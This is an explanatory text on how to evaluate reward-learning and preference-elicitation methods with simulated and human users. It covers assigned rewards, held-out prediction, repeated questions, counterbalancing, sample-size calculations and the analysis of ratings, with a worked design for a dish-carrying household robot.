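Developers often have to make decisions before they have users to ask. In *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, Maiorano (2026) proposes using language models at this stage to suggest where people might struggle. The model receives a description of a user, a task and the text on the screen. It returns the steps the user would take, one point of difficulty and a suggested fix, along with simulated ratings of satisfaction, effort and usability.

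Maiorano proposes that a team could use the points of difficulty to decide what to examine next, and repeat the process after each change. Maiorano does not claim that these ratings measure satisfaction or usability. This use is more modest than replacing a user study, and mistakes do less harm. If a simulated passenger wrongly complains that a button is hard to find, a designer loses only the minute it takes to check, but a made-up satisfaction score could lead a company to release a car that people dislike teaching.

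Even this modest use has little support so far. Maiorano compared the simulated difficulties with complaints in app reviews, customer support messages and software issue reports, after sorting both into categories such as navigation and slowness. One measure of agreement is

overlap = Σ min(Sᵢ, Pᵢ) / Σ max(Sᵢ, Pᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the amount of simulated complaints in category i and Pᵢ is the amount of real ones. If 80% of the simulated complaints concern navigation and 20% concern slowness, while the real proportions are the reverse, the overlap is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1.

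The highest overlap with app reviews or support messages was 0.128. When Maiorano repeatedly resampled the reviews to check the most successful matching method, the overlap fell to 0 for all three sets of reviews tested. In one model's runs, nearly every simulated complaint was about navigation, while the most common complaints in one set of real reviews were about slowness and errors.

The real complaints came from different products, including a dating app, so the low overlap is unsurprising. The comparison cannot show whether the simulated complaints were accurate for their own product, and Maiorano did not run a user study. A better test would have people use the same product, then count how many of their difficulties the model had listed beforehand and how many of the listed difficulties nobody experienced.

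### What remains of the three premises

The first premise holds for simulated users that consist of a reward and a choice model, including those with a penalty for each question. It is false for language models, whose responses can reflect patterns in human writing that no designer specified. They could respond differently to the two systems in the thought experiment if the prompt mentioned the waiting and the labels. But a designer who had not noticed that the labels were confusing would probably leave them out of the prompt.

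None of the objections challenges the second premise. A formula can calculate one influence on effort, such as how close two options are, but the other influences remain. The interviews by Balepur and colleagues directly support the premise, since trust affected which suggestions people accepted.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which applies to language models as much as to formulas. Bıyık and colleagues validated a rule for how easy single questions are by asking people. Balepur and colleagues, and Wang and Hu, tested language models in the same way and found them inadequate for the measures they studied. A future model could pass such a test, and its simulated ratings would then count as evidence about systems and users like those in the test.

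Simulation alone provides no evidence about satisfaction, felt effort or reuse, but it can provide some when combined with a rule that researchers have checked against people. That evidence is stronger if they checked the rule for the same measure and on similar systems. For example, a rule that predicts which questions people find easy may not predict whether they will want to answer such questions again next week.

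## Finding a true reward to compare with when the user is a person

A study with people can measure satisfaction and effort, but the participants' true reward weights are hidden, so researchers cannot score reward recovery as they would in a simulation. Researchers can either give participants a reward and ask them to answer as if it were their own, or let them keep their own rewards and use measures that don't need the true weights.

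### Assigned rewards

Suppose a researcher tells a passenger, "You are late for a flight, so speed matters four times as much to you as distance from other cars." If the passenger follows this instruction, the true weights are 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for distance, and the researcher can calculate alignment and regret as in a simulation. Unlike a simulated user, the passenger still misreads clips and gets tired, so the learner is tested on real human errors.

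The researcher also knows the correct answer to every query and can count each participant's mistakes. The researcher can then correct those mistakes and rerun the learner on the same queries to measure how much they lowered alignment. If alignment is 0.80 with the participant's answers and 0.95 with the corrected ones, most of the shortfall came from the participant's mistakes rather than from the learner.

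#### Teaching people to want mushrooms

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to play mushroom foragers. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour and smell, each with three possible values. Participants learned to read a reward function and calculate a mushroom's "tastiness" from it. They then answered five queries for each of six reward functions, and could consult the reward function while answering. Two of the reward functions depended on all six features, two on three features, and two on a single feature.

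The 36 participants formed three groups of 12. The first group only chose between pairs of mushrooms. The second also compared each pair feature by feature, and the third did all of this and also described in words which features mattered.

The learner treats any feature missing from the description as irrelevant to that choice. Swapping the two mushrooms' values for that feature while keeping the same answer gives an extra training example. If someone mentions only colour, there are up to 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to swap the other five features, so one answer can become 32 examples.

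Peng and colleagues scored each learned reward by the probability it gave to the truly best mushroom. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered, which matched the results with oracle users. The error bars come from five training runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a different 12 people.

Compared with the first group, the second found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), felt more frustrated (p = 0.01) and took longer (p = 0.03). The third group did not differ significantly from the first on any of these measures, although it had the most to do. Peng and colleagues think that describing what matters is more natural than judging every feature. That may be right, but with 12 people per group, a test reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the study may have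 missed some extra effort in the third group.

The assigned reward also made the feature questions easier in one respect, because participants could look up whether colour counted. People answering from their own tastes may not know whether colour matters to them, or may name whatever feature they notice first. The study therefore shows that people can report feature preferences they have been given, which is easier than working out their own.

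#### From an instruction to a set of weights

*CRED* told its 25 participants in words that the robot should avoid passing over electronics on the tabletop and avoid crossing asphalt roads outdoors. It also told them that routes over grass might use more energy. Each participant answered six queries per task with each of three methods.

The CRED method changes the scene, for example by moving objects on the table, and shows two trajectories, each the best under a different set of candidate weights. The researchers compared it with two alternatives. One chose from random trajectories in randomly changed scenes. The other kept the scene the same and showed variations on the best trajectory under its current estimate. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of possible feature values.

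| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories | Variations on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of comparing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED was significantly more accurate in every comparison except the one with random trajectories on the tabletop, where its median was 0.97 against 0.75. The test ranks participants' differences by size, so a few large differences in the other direction can make the result non-significant despite a clear gap between medians. There were some such outliers, and the researchers suspect that those participants had not followed the instructions. A low score can therefore mean either that the learner failed or that it correctly learned what a participant wanted, when that differed from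 the instructions.

Even participants who followed the instructions had to guess the weights. The true tabletop weights were −2 for electronics, −1 for path length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories. Participants couldn't infer from "avoid electronics" that a short path matters half as much. Someone who cared only about electronics would have an alignment of 0.89 with the true weights, so a learner that recovered this person's preferences perfectly would still score below 1. The reward correlation would also be 0.89 if the features varied independently and by equal amounts over the grid. This mismatch matters less for comparing methods, because each participant used all three, but it makes a score of 0.78 hard to interpret on its own.

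Assigning participants a reward also made it possible to check whether the simulated results held with people. In the navigation simulation, random trajectories were the only alternative with randomised scenes that did not do worse than CRED, but with people they did clearly worse. These trajectories did not have to reach the goal, which gave the learner more variety but made them harder for people to interpret. That may not explain the whole change, because the human study also stopped after six queries.

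### How instructions change the answers

Two people can have the same reward and still compare clips by different rules. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether researchers can influence which rule people use. (In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, an AI system learns from people's judgements.) The results below come from the paper's April 2026 version.

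Participants first learned the rewards in a delivery game by driving a van around a grid. Each square of ordinary road subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1, and reaching the destination added 50. They then compared short clips, usually of three moves.

Suppose the van starts six moves from the destination, so the best possible final score is 45. In clip A, it drives three squares straight towards the destination. Its score so far is −3, and it can still finish with 45. In clip B, it picks up two coins but ends up seven moves away. Its score so far is −1, but it can finish with 43 at most. Clip B is better by the score so far, and clip A is better by the opportunity cost, meaning the points the van has given up compared with the best route. (The paper calls this quantity "regret", but it describes a clip rather than a learned reward.)

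In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's score so far, others saw its opportunity cost, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers. After exclusions, the three groups had 39, 43 and 42 people. Each group that saw numbers gave answers that fitted the quantity it saw significantly better than the control group's answers did (p < 0.01).

In a second experiment, the researchers taught participants one of the two rules and gave them practice with feedback. Both groups of ten moved towards the rule they had learned (p < 0.01). Participants also rated how much they agreed with their rule, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for the rule based on the best possible final score but only 4.2 for the rule based on the score so far, so people can evidently follow a rule that they often think is wrong.

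Even the wording of the question had some effect. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", answers moved slightly but significantly towards the score so far (p < 0.05). Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" did not change answers significantly. Each group had only nine people.

In an assigned-reward study, the learner can therefore recover the wrong reward even from participants who understood the right one. This can happen if participants judge clips by where the van could still get to while the learner assumes that they add up points. Using complete trajectories avoids this particular problem, because the two rules give the same answer when two routes have the same start, both run to the end and nothing depends on chance.

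Getting people to answer as the learner's formula assumes doesn't always improve the recovered reward either. Participants who had learned to use the score so far gave answers that fitted that rule better than the control group's did, but the learner recovered worse rewards from those answers. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity described earlier, where several rewards fit the same answers.

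Training can also tire participants. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then had to apply it in a new spaceship game, those taught the simpler rule still followed it. Those taught the opportunity-cost rule agreed with it more, but their answers fitted it no better than the control group's. They also found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 out of 7) and were less confident that they could work out the quantity (4.6 against 6.0). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, but note that the control group's answers already fitted this rule quite well, which left less room for improvement.

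### The cost of assigning a reward

Many people fail to learn the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 participants for poor understanding or inattention in the experiment that taught rules, and 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. They also excluded anyone who ever chose a clip that ended in the worst outcome, hitting a sheep, over one that did not. This is a reasonable attention check, but it removes some of the errors that a deployed system would face. The results describe people who understood the task well, and a study that reports such results should include the number of people excluded.

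A more basic problem with an assigned reward is that it tests how well people apply an instruction. Participants have to remember what the researcher wants instead of deciding what they want themselves, so they could report a lower or higher workload than they would with their own preferences.

Satisfaction ratings lose the most meaning when participants are assigned a reward, as in the study of virtual rooms. A participant who gives a 7 might only mean that the robot did what they were told to want, and the same person might find its long detours ridiculous at home. Ratings of the teaching process mean more, since participants really use the buttons and wait for the system, whoever chose the reward. But a stated willingness to reuse the system is hard to interpret when the participant never got anything they wanted from it.

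The assigned reward also usually consists of features that the learner already has. Like most simulations, such a study therefore doesn't test how the learner handles a user who cares about something outside those features, such as a passenger who cares about the view.

### Predicting answers the learner has not seen

When participants keep their own rewards, researchers can withhold some of their answers from the learner and test whether it predicts them. Accuracy is the share of held-out answers to which the learner gave the higher probability. Log-likelihood also takes into account how sure the learner was:

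log-likelihood = Σ ln P(the person's actual answer)

It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. In the example below, two learners predict the same five held-out comparisons.

| Learner | Probability given to each actual answer | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 80% | −2.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 80% | −4.65 |
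| Coin toss | 0.5 for all five | 50% on average | −3.47 |

Both learners get four answers right, but the overconfident learner is almost certain of its wrong prediction. Its log-likelihood is worse than a coin toss would get, so a researcher who reported only accuracy would miss the problem.

Neither number measures the distance to the true reward. Both depend on the questions, because a set of obvious choices makes every learner look good. Researchers therefore need to test all methods on the same held-out questions, which the learner must not have chosen. With ten answers per person and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error for one person is about 13 percentage points, so researchers also have to pool many participants.

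#### The slider study

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, used held-out prediction to test a new kind of answer. Instead of choosing a trajectory, the user moves a slider between them to show how much better one is. In the model without errors, the slider's position is

position = (R(A) − R(B)) / (α × largest possible difference)

with a limit of 1 in either direction. The number α describes how readily a person goes to the end of the slider. If the largest possible difference is 2 and α = 1, a difference of 0.5 puts the slider at 0.25. A plain choice would only reveal that A is better.

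In a driving simulation with ten features, the researchers ran 284 simulated users per method and compared the slider with a three-way choice that included "about equal". When the system chose its queries by information gain, alignment after 20 queries was 0.77 with the three-way choice and 0.86 with the slider (an appendix gives 0.79 and 0.90). Relative reward was 0.97 with the three-way choice and 1 with the slider.

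Two groups, of 18 and 14 people, taught a robot to serve a drink "in the manner they prefer". They answered ten queries per method, gave the best trajectory under each learned reward a rating from 1 to 5, and answered ten more slider questions that were held out from training.

| Study and method | Held-out log-likelihood | Rating of the learned trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| First: slider, information gain | −29.7 | 4.2 |
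| First: slider, random queries | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| First: choice, random queries | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| Second: slider, information gain | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| Second: choice, information gain | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The slider led to much better predictions with both ways of choosing queries (p < 0.001). The held-out questions also used the slider, so they might have favoured the learner trained on it. The researchers checked for this in the first study's data by using a mixture of three slider questions and three choices, and the slider still did better (p < 0.05).

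The best method in each study did only slightly better than an uninformed guess, assuming that the published figures use natural logarithms and the probability of each position. The slider had 21 positions, so treating them all as equally likely would give a log-likelihood of 10 × ln(1/21), or −30.4. Predicting an exact position is a hard test, and a learner that fails it may still correctly predict which trajectory the person prefers. Wilde and colleagues say that log-likelihood has no direct interpretation and is more suitable for comparing methods. But it can also miss differences between methods. In their simulations with noisier users, all methods had nearly the same log-likelihood, even though the slider still improved alignment.

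Participants' ratings of the learned trajectories did not differ significantly between the slider and choices. The researchers suggest that ten queries were enough to find a trajectory people liked with either method, but that prediction also requires ranking mediocre trajectories. Similarly, in their simulation, relative reward was almost perfect while alignment could still improve. Participants also found choices easier than the slider, with average ratings of 4.5 against 3.8 in the first study and 4.6 against 3.6 in the second (p < 0.01). A designer may therefore prefer choices for finding one good way to serve a drink and the slider for predicting the customer's reactions.

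### Comparing the behaviour that each reward produces

Researchers can also skip prediction and ask people to choose between the behaviours that two learned rewards produce in new situations, as Basu and colleagues did with their drivers. Like regret, this method counts only the reward errors that change the behaviour.

The trajectory that participants prefer may still be bad, so it helps to add a third trajectory, such as one the participant has tuned by hand, or to collect ratings, as in the slider study. But ratings of a single trajectory per method give little evidence of how the methods perform in other situations.

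The win rate depends on which situations are tested. Suppose the rewards learned by a new method and a baseline produce the same behaviour in 80 of 100 situations, and people prefer the new method's behaviour in 15 of the other 20. Testing only where the two differ saves time and gives a win rate of 75%, but a user would notice an improvement in only 15 of the 100 situations and a decline in five. A study that selects situations this way should also report how often the behaviours differed.

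### Repeating questions to find the limit

If a learner predicts 85% of a person's answers, the other 15% could be its own errors or the person's inconsistency. Asking some questions twice helps to separate them. Suppose that on each question a person gives their usual answer with probability q, and that the two answers are independent. The chance that they agree is

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For q = 0.9, this is 0.82. Working backwards,

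q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

so if the answers agree 82% of the time, even a learner that knows the person's usual answer to every question can predict only 90% of their answers. A score of 85% is then close to the limit.

The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard. If half are obvious (q = 1) and half are toss-ups (q = 0.5), the answers agree 75% of the time. The formula then gives a limit of 85%, but the real limit is 75%. In general, the limit lies between the agreement rate and the formula's answer, so for 82% agreement it is between 82% and 90%.

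People may remember their first answer and repeat it, so a question and its repeat should be far apart. The trajectories should also swap sides, because otherwise a person who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent. Five repeats per person are too few to estimate each person's consistency, but 20 people give 100 pairs and a standard error of about four percentage points, or somewhat more if people differ in how consistent they are.

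A person can answer consistently and still be wrong, for example by always choosing the clip that looks faster. Repeating questions can reveal this only if the person was assigned a reward to judge by, so that their answers can be checked against it. Someone who gives the same wrong answer twice has probably misunderstood the reward, while someone who gives one right and one wrong answer has probably made a careless mistake.

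### Preferences that form during the questions

All these methods assume that the person has one reward throughout the session. A passenger who has never thought about lane changes may only form an opinion after seeing several clips. Suppose this passenger starts with weights of (0.8, 0.2) for speed and distance and settles on (0.3, 0.7) after seeing a few near misses. A learner that assumes a fixed reward treats the conflict between early and late answers as noise, and might estimate weights near (0.55, 0.45), which match neither the passenger's initial weights nor the final ones.

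Asking the questions can itself cause such changes. Before the slider study began, participants filled in a form about their preferred drink, speed and so on, which the researchers included to encourage consistent answers. The form may have recorded preferences that people already had, or it may have prompted them to make up their minds. If it prompted them, the results are less applicable to people who start without filling in a form, though this is not a problem if users of the real system would fill in the same one.

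Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that such answers are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of a stable preference. Their own experiments partly support this, because displays and wording changed the answers while the taught reward stayed the same. The experiments do not show that people's underlying preferences changed.

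Repeating questions can help detect a real change in a person's preferences. If an early and a late answer to the same question disagree more often than two late answers do, the preferences have probably shifted. If the late answers also disagree with each other, tiredness is a more likely explanation.

When a user's preferences shift during a session, researchers have to decide which preferences to test the learner against. Held-out questions spread over the whole session favour a learner that fits the average, while questions at the end favour one that has tracked the changes. The end is usually the better choice, because the user has to live with the robot afterwards. If two methods ask different questions, each may also lead the same person towards a different preference. Both learners could then be accurate, so the researcher would need to ask the person a week later which behaviour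 they still prefer.

### What each method can answer

| Method | How far is the learned reward from the true one? | How well does it predict the person's answers? | Which behaviour does the person prefer? | How reliable are the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned reward | Measures this, if the person follows the instruction | Only for answers under the instruction | No, the person judges by the instruction | Shows departures from the assigned reward |
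| Held-out answers | No | Yes, best for comparing methods | No | No, errors may be the learner's or the person's |
| Behaviour comparison | No | No | Yes, but both may be bad | No |
| Rating of learned behaviour | No | No | Roughly, and suggests whether it is good | No |
| Repeated questions | No | Estimates the highest possible accuracy | No | Shows consistency, but not correctness |

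## A study that measures both reward recovery and user experience

Suppose a household robot carries dishes from the dining table to the kitchen. Its reward function has five features: speed, noise, distance from people, distance from furniture and how far the dishes tilt. The robot learns the weights from comparison queries, and a team wants to compare two ways of choosing those queries. The standard method picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. The focused method does the same but chooses only among pairs that differ mainly in one or two features.

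Focused questions should be easier to answer because users have less to compare. But the focused method has fewer pairs to choose from, so it may learn less from each answer. The team can test both possibilities in three stages and a follow-up session.

| Stage | Who answers | Question | Primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Simulated users | Which methods are worth testing with people, and with how many queries? | Regret |
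| Two | 16 people with assigned rewards | Which method recovers the reward better? | Regret |
| Three | 36 people with their own preferences | Which method takes less effort? | Workload |
| Follow-up | The same 36 people, a week later | Which method do they choose to use again? | The choice they make |

Each question has one primary outcome, which the team writes down before collecting data. Testing ten independent outcomes at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one significant difference even if the methods are identical. The team can report other measures, such as alignment and answering time, as secondary results. In their study of speech and gestures, El Alaoui and colleagues treated task completion as the primary outcome and time, accuracy, workload and preference as exploratory. They did not preregister this plan, so readers cannot check that they chose the primary outcome before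 seeing the results.

### Stage one: simulated users

The team starts with versions of the focused method that allow the trajectories to differ in one, two or three features. It tests these versions, the standard method and random questions on the same 200 simulated users, then measures regret in 50 kitchens that did not appear in the queries. The team can drop any version that, with an oracle user, does no better than random questions.

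Next, the team varies how often the simulated users make mistakes, while keeping the learner's assumed β fixed. The case for the focused method is that people will make fewer mistakes. A simulation can't show whether they do, but it can show how many fewer would be enough. If a correct answer would split the candidate weights evenly and the user answers wrongly with probability e, the answer provides

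information = 1 − H(e)

where H(e) is the entropy of the error, in bits. With 25% errors, an answer provides 0.19 bits, and with 15% errors it provides 0.39. If simpler pairs reduced mistakes by that much, each answer would be worth twice as much, and the focused method could win even if its questions were otherwise much less informative.

The team can therefore run both methods at every combination of error rates and mark where the better-performing method changes. In stage two, the team will learn which combination matches real people's error rates.

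The simulation also helps the team choose the number of queries. Suppose regret levels off after about 25 queries and the methods differ most between the fifth and the twentieth. The team chooses 15 queries, because 40 would tire participants and hide the difference between the methods, both of which would have nearly finished learning by then.

The query budget affects how large the advantage appears. In the simulations of *Asking Smarter Questions*, the informed prior's average advantage was larger after five queries (13.0%) than after ten, and the largest advantage in any setting was 30.8%, after four queries. The budget should therefore be a number of questions that real users would tolerate, rather than the number that most favors the new method.

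### Equal questions or equal time

Suppose people need 24 seconds to answer a standard question and 16 seconds to answer a focused one. Fifteen questions then take six minutes with the standard method and four with the focused method. Comparing the methods after the same number of questions shows which one has better questions, but comparing them after the same amount of time is closer to what a busy customer cares about.

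The team gives everyone 15 questions per method and records when each answer arrives. It can then compare the methods at four minutes, when the standard method has had ten answers and the focused method 15. It can't compare workload at four minutes, because participants rate it once, after the last question. If customers will have a fixed time for teaching, it would be better to stop both methods after, say, five minutes and let the number of questions vary.

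### Stage two: assigned rewards

Sixteen people teach the robot assigned rewards, so the team can calculate regret as it did in the simulation. The team can also count people's mistakes and see where their error rates fall on the map from stage one. If the focused method does worse even though people answer its questions more accurately, the questions are probably not informative enough.

Each participant uses both methods and is assigned a different reward for each. One reward is for a household where a baby is asleep, so noise matters most, and the other is for a household where a toddler is running about, so distance from people matters most. Using the same reward twice would give the second method an advantage, because participants would already know the reward well.

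One household may be harder to teach than the other, and people may improve with practice or get tired. The team therefore counterbalances both the order of the methods and the pairing of methods with households. Two orders and two pairings make four combinations, and four people are assigned to each.

El Alaoui and colleagues had a harder version of this problem because they had three conditions and three sets of tasks. They used all six possible orders of the conditions. In every block of six participants, each condition appeared twice in each position and twice with each set of tasks, and each set appeared twice in each position. They fixed the assignments before recruiting anyone, so experimenters could not pick a convenient order on the day.

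Counterbalancing cancels an order effect only if the effect is the same for both methods. Someone who starts with focused questions may learn to check one feature at a time and then use this habit with the standard method, while someone who starts with the standard method gets no such help. The team can check for this by comparing the methods using only the first half of each session, although with eight people per method it would detect only a very large difference.

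### Within-subjects or between-subjects

Each person tries every method in a within-subjects design but only one in a between-subjects design, which prevents carryover from one method to the next but makes the result more sensitive to differences between people. Two studies of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) show this trade-off. Each had 11 participants and measured practical success separately from workload.

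The TAC is a score that helps engineers who write reward functions by hand. It measures how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts pairs that are tied only for the person. The score doesn't require a ground-truth reward, and it ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are six pairs with no ties and the reward function ranks one opposite to the person, the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

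*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a within-subjects study in which participants chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water in a small grid. Each participant chose with the reward functions alone, with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) added, and with both the TAC and a plot of the rankings. The study measured success as how often participants picked the reward function that trained better agents.

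In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a between-subjects design and a harder task. Eleven participants set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander, trying to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. All of them could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and measured success as the share of 125 test runs in which the lander touched down on the target pad.

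| Study and condition | Mean success | Mean workload |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: reward functions alone | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| 2025: with TAC | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| 2025: with TAC and plot | 0.95 | 1.83 |
| 2026: without TAC (5 people) | 0.20 | 4.07 |
| 2026: with TAC (6 people) | 0.63 | 2.81 |

In both studies, participants had significantly higher success and lower workload with the TAC. The 2025 result is easier to trust because each participant worked both with and without the TAC. Three participants made perfect choices even without it, so in a between-subjects study the result could have depended on which group they happened to be in.

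In the 2026 study, four of the five people without the TAC had a success rate of 0, and the fifth had 0.992. The six people with the TAC had rates of 0, 0.168, 0.6, 0.992, 1 and 1. The difference in success was significant (p = 0.042), but the test was one-sided, so it counted only an advantage for the TAC as evidence. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value for success to 0.08 and raise the p-value for workload from 0.018 to about 0.04.

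The researchers had good reason to use a between-subjects design. Everyone worked on the same lander, so a participant who had found good weights with the TAC could have entered them again without it. The household robot's team can avoid this problem by changing the assigned reward, so they use a within-subjects design.

### How many people

Let d be the standardised difference, meaning the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the participants' differences. A paired comparison with a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists) needs about

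n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 1.96² / 2

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The last term is a small correction, needed because the researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same data.

For d = 0.5, this gives 31.4 + 1.9 = 33.3, so the study needs 34 people. For d = 0.8, it gives 12.3 + 1.9 = 14.2, so it needs 15. The team rounds these up to 36 and 16 so that the four counterbalanced groups are equal in size.

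A between-subjects study needs about 64 people per group, or 128 in total, to detect a difference of half the standard deviation of people's scores. A within-subjects study can detect the same difference with 34 people if each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5. It needs fewer if the correlation is higher.

The value of d should be based on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the team would change methods only for a workload difference of at least 5 points out of 100. If a pilot suggests that participants' differences have a standard deviation of 10, then d = 0.5. For recovery, if the team cares about a drop in regret of at least 4 percentage points and the standard deviation is 5, then d = 0.8. Using the effect size from a small earlier study is riskier, because small studies that find significant results tend to overestimate the effect.

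### Stage three: people with their own preferences

The 36 people in stage three are new because participants from stage two would have more practice than an ordinary customer and might still be thinking about the sleeping baby. Each new participant has one session of about 45 minutes.

1. The participant practises on an unrelated task, such as a robot watering plants. The team does not analyse these answers.
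2. The participant answers 15 questions from one method, then rates the workload and how easy the questions were.
3. After a five-minute break, the participant does the same with the other method.
4. The participant answers 20 held-out questions that neither method chose. Five of them appear twice, to check consistency.
5. The participant watches the two learned behaviours side by side in ten new kitchens, without labels, then rates each one and chooses the better.
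6. The experimenter explains which system produced which behaviour, and the participant says which system they would use again.

Participants rate the teaching before they see what the robot learned. Otherwise, the more they liked the robot's behavior, the easier they might remember the questions being. They see neither system's results until both systems have finished asking questions, so the first result cannot affect how they answer or rate the second system. They also answer the held-out questions before seeing the results, because watching the robot could change what they want from it.

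The question about which system people would reuse has to come last, because they cannot sensibly choose between the two until they know how tedious each one was and how well it learned.

In the 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues gave participants the workload questionnaire right after they finished setting the weights, so the ratings did not depend on the final landings. But participants with the TAC had seen a score of their progress throughout, and one of the six workload scales measures how successful people felt. Some of the drop in workload may therefore reflect reassurance rather than an easier task. Reassurance probably does not explain the whole drop, since these participants also reported less effort and frustration.

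#### Expectations and politeness

Participants who know which system is new may rate it higher to be helpful. The screen therefore labels the systems "Blue" and "Green", and for half the participants the standard method is Blue. The experimenter doesn't know which is which, and stays out of sight while participants fill in the questionnaires. Nobody tells participants that the people running the study built the robot.

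El Alaoui and colleagues also gave their conditions neutral names and did not tell participants which one they favoured. Participants could probably guess, since one version accepted gestures that the others did not. Hiding the favoured method should work better for the dish-carrying robot, because both methods show two clips and two buttons.

Participants may still rate both systems higher out of politeness, so the team should report the difference between the two ratings rather than a satisfaction score of 6.2 out of 7 on its own.

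#### Novelty and fatigue

A robot's first few questions are interesting whichever method chose them. Some of this novelty wears off during the practice task, before measurement begins, and counterbalancing spreads the rest across both methods. El Alaoui and colleagues similarly gave participants three minutes to try every kind of input before the first condition.

To limit fatigue, the team keeps each of the two blocks of questions to about five minutes, puts a break between them, and uses short questionnaires. It also checks whether people answer the repeated questions less consistently towards the end. Fatigue lowers the quality of the held-out answers, but both learners predict the same answers, so it should not favour either much.

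### A free choice a week later

At the end of stage three, participants have only said which system they would use again. A week later, they come back, and the robot has to learn a new task, carrying laundry. They can teach it with Blue, teach it with Green, or leave it on its factory settings. A short clip reminds them what each system's questions were like.

Participants receive the same payment whatever they choose and can leave as soon as they finish, so teaching the robot takes about five minutes of their own time. If the payment covered a fixed hour, they might teach it just to pass the time.

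The option to skip matters because without it, everyone would count as a returning user, including people who disliked both Blue and Green. The results of any vote depend on the options. In the 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 participants which of the three conditions gave the most useful information, and 82% chose one of the two with the TAC. If participants had voted at random, the expected share would be 67%, with a 23% chance of reaching at least 82%. By contrast, all 11 said that one of the TAC conditions made the decision easiest, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

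If 30 of the 36 participants choose to teach the laundry task, at least 21 of them must pick the same system for the preference to be statistically significant. The team should also report how many people chose the system they had said they would reuse. If 24 had said they would reuse the focused system but only 14 do, a company that planned around the stated figure would overestimate reuse.

Some people may not return, and they could be the ones who found teaching most tedious. The team should report how many people didn't return and how they had rated each system. Even if everyone returns, one choice after a week doesn't show what people would do over months at home, but it is better evidence of reuse than a questionnaire.

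### Analysing the ratings

In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers from a major conference on human-robot interaction and found that only three had both designed their rating scales properly and tested them correctly. They recommend at least four items for anything as complex as trust or usability, each with five to nine response options. They also suggest no more than 40 items in total, since people start to answer carelessly after several minutes.

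The team therefore measures ease of teaching with four statements instead of one. It checks that Cronbach's α is at least 0.7, which Schrum and colleagues cite as the usual minimum, and that the statements seem to measure the same thing. After each method, participants rate the four statements and the six workload scales. These ten ratings take about half a minute.

#### Ordinal data

Ratings on a single item are ordinal: they have an order, but the steps between them may be unequal. Moving from 6 to 7 may take a much bigger improvement than moving from 4 to 5. For such ratings, Schrum and colleagues recommend reporting the median instead of the mean and using tests that do not assume equal steps or a normal distribution. They cite research in which the t-test, which compares means, gave too many false positives on single items with samples of 5 to 15.

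They worry less about the total of several items, which behaves more like an ordinary measurement. The team can therefore use a paired t-test for average workload if the 36 differences are not badly skewed. If they are, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, is safer.

#### Many ratings from each person

Thirty-six people each rate two behaviours in ten kitchens, giving 720 ratings. As with the drivers' ratings described earlier, the team should not treat these as independent. The simplest solution is to average each person's ten ratings for each method and compare the 36 pairs of averages.

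A mixed model uses the individual ratings and separates the sources of variation:

rating = average + method + person + (person × method) + kitchen + error

The "person" term allows for generous and strict raters. The "person × method" term allows some people to like the focused method's results more than others do. Leaving out this term is a common mistake that can make the p-value too small. If most ratings are 6 or 7, an ordinal version of the model, which predicts the chance of each rating, fits better.

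A formula shows why more kitchens are no substitute for more people. Let s be the standard deviation of people's true preference for one method's results over the other's, and e the standard deviation of the noise in a single rating. With n people and m kitchens, the standard error of the average difference is

√(s² / n + 2e² / (n × m))

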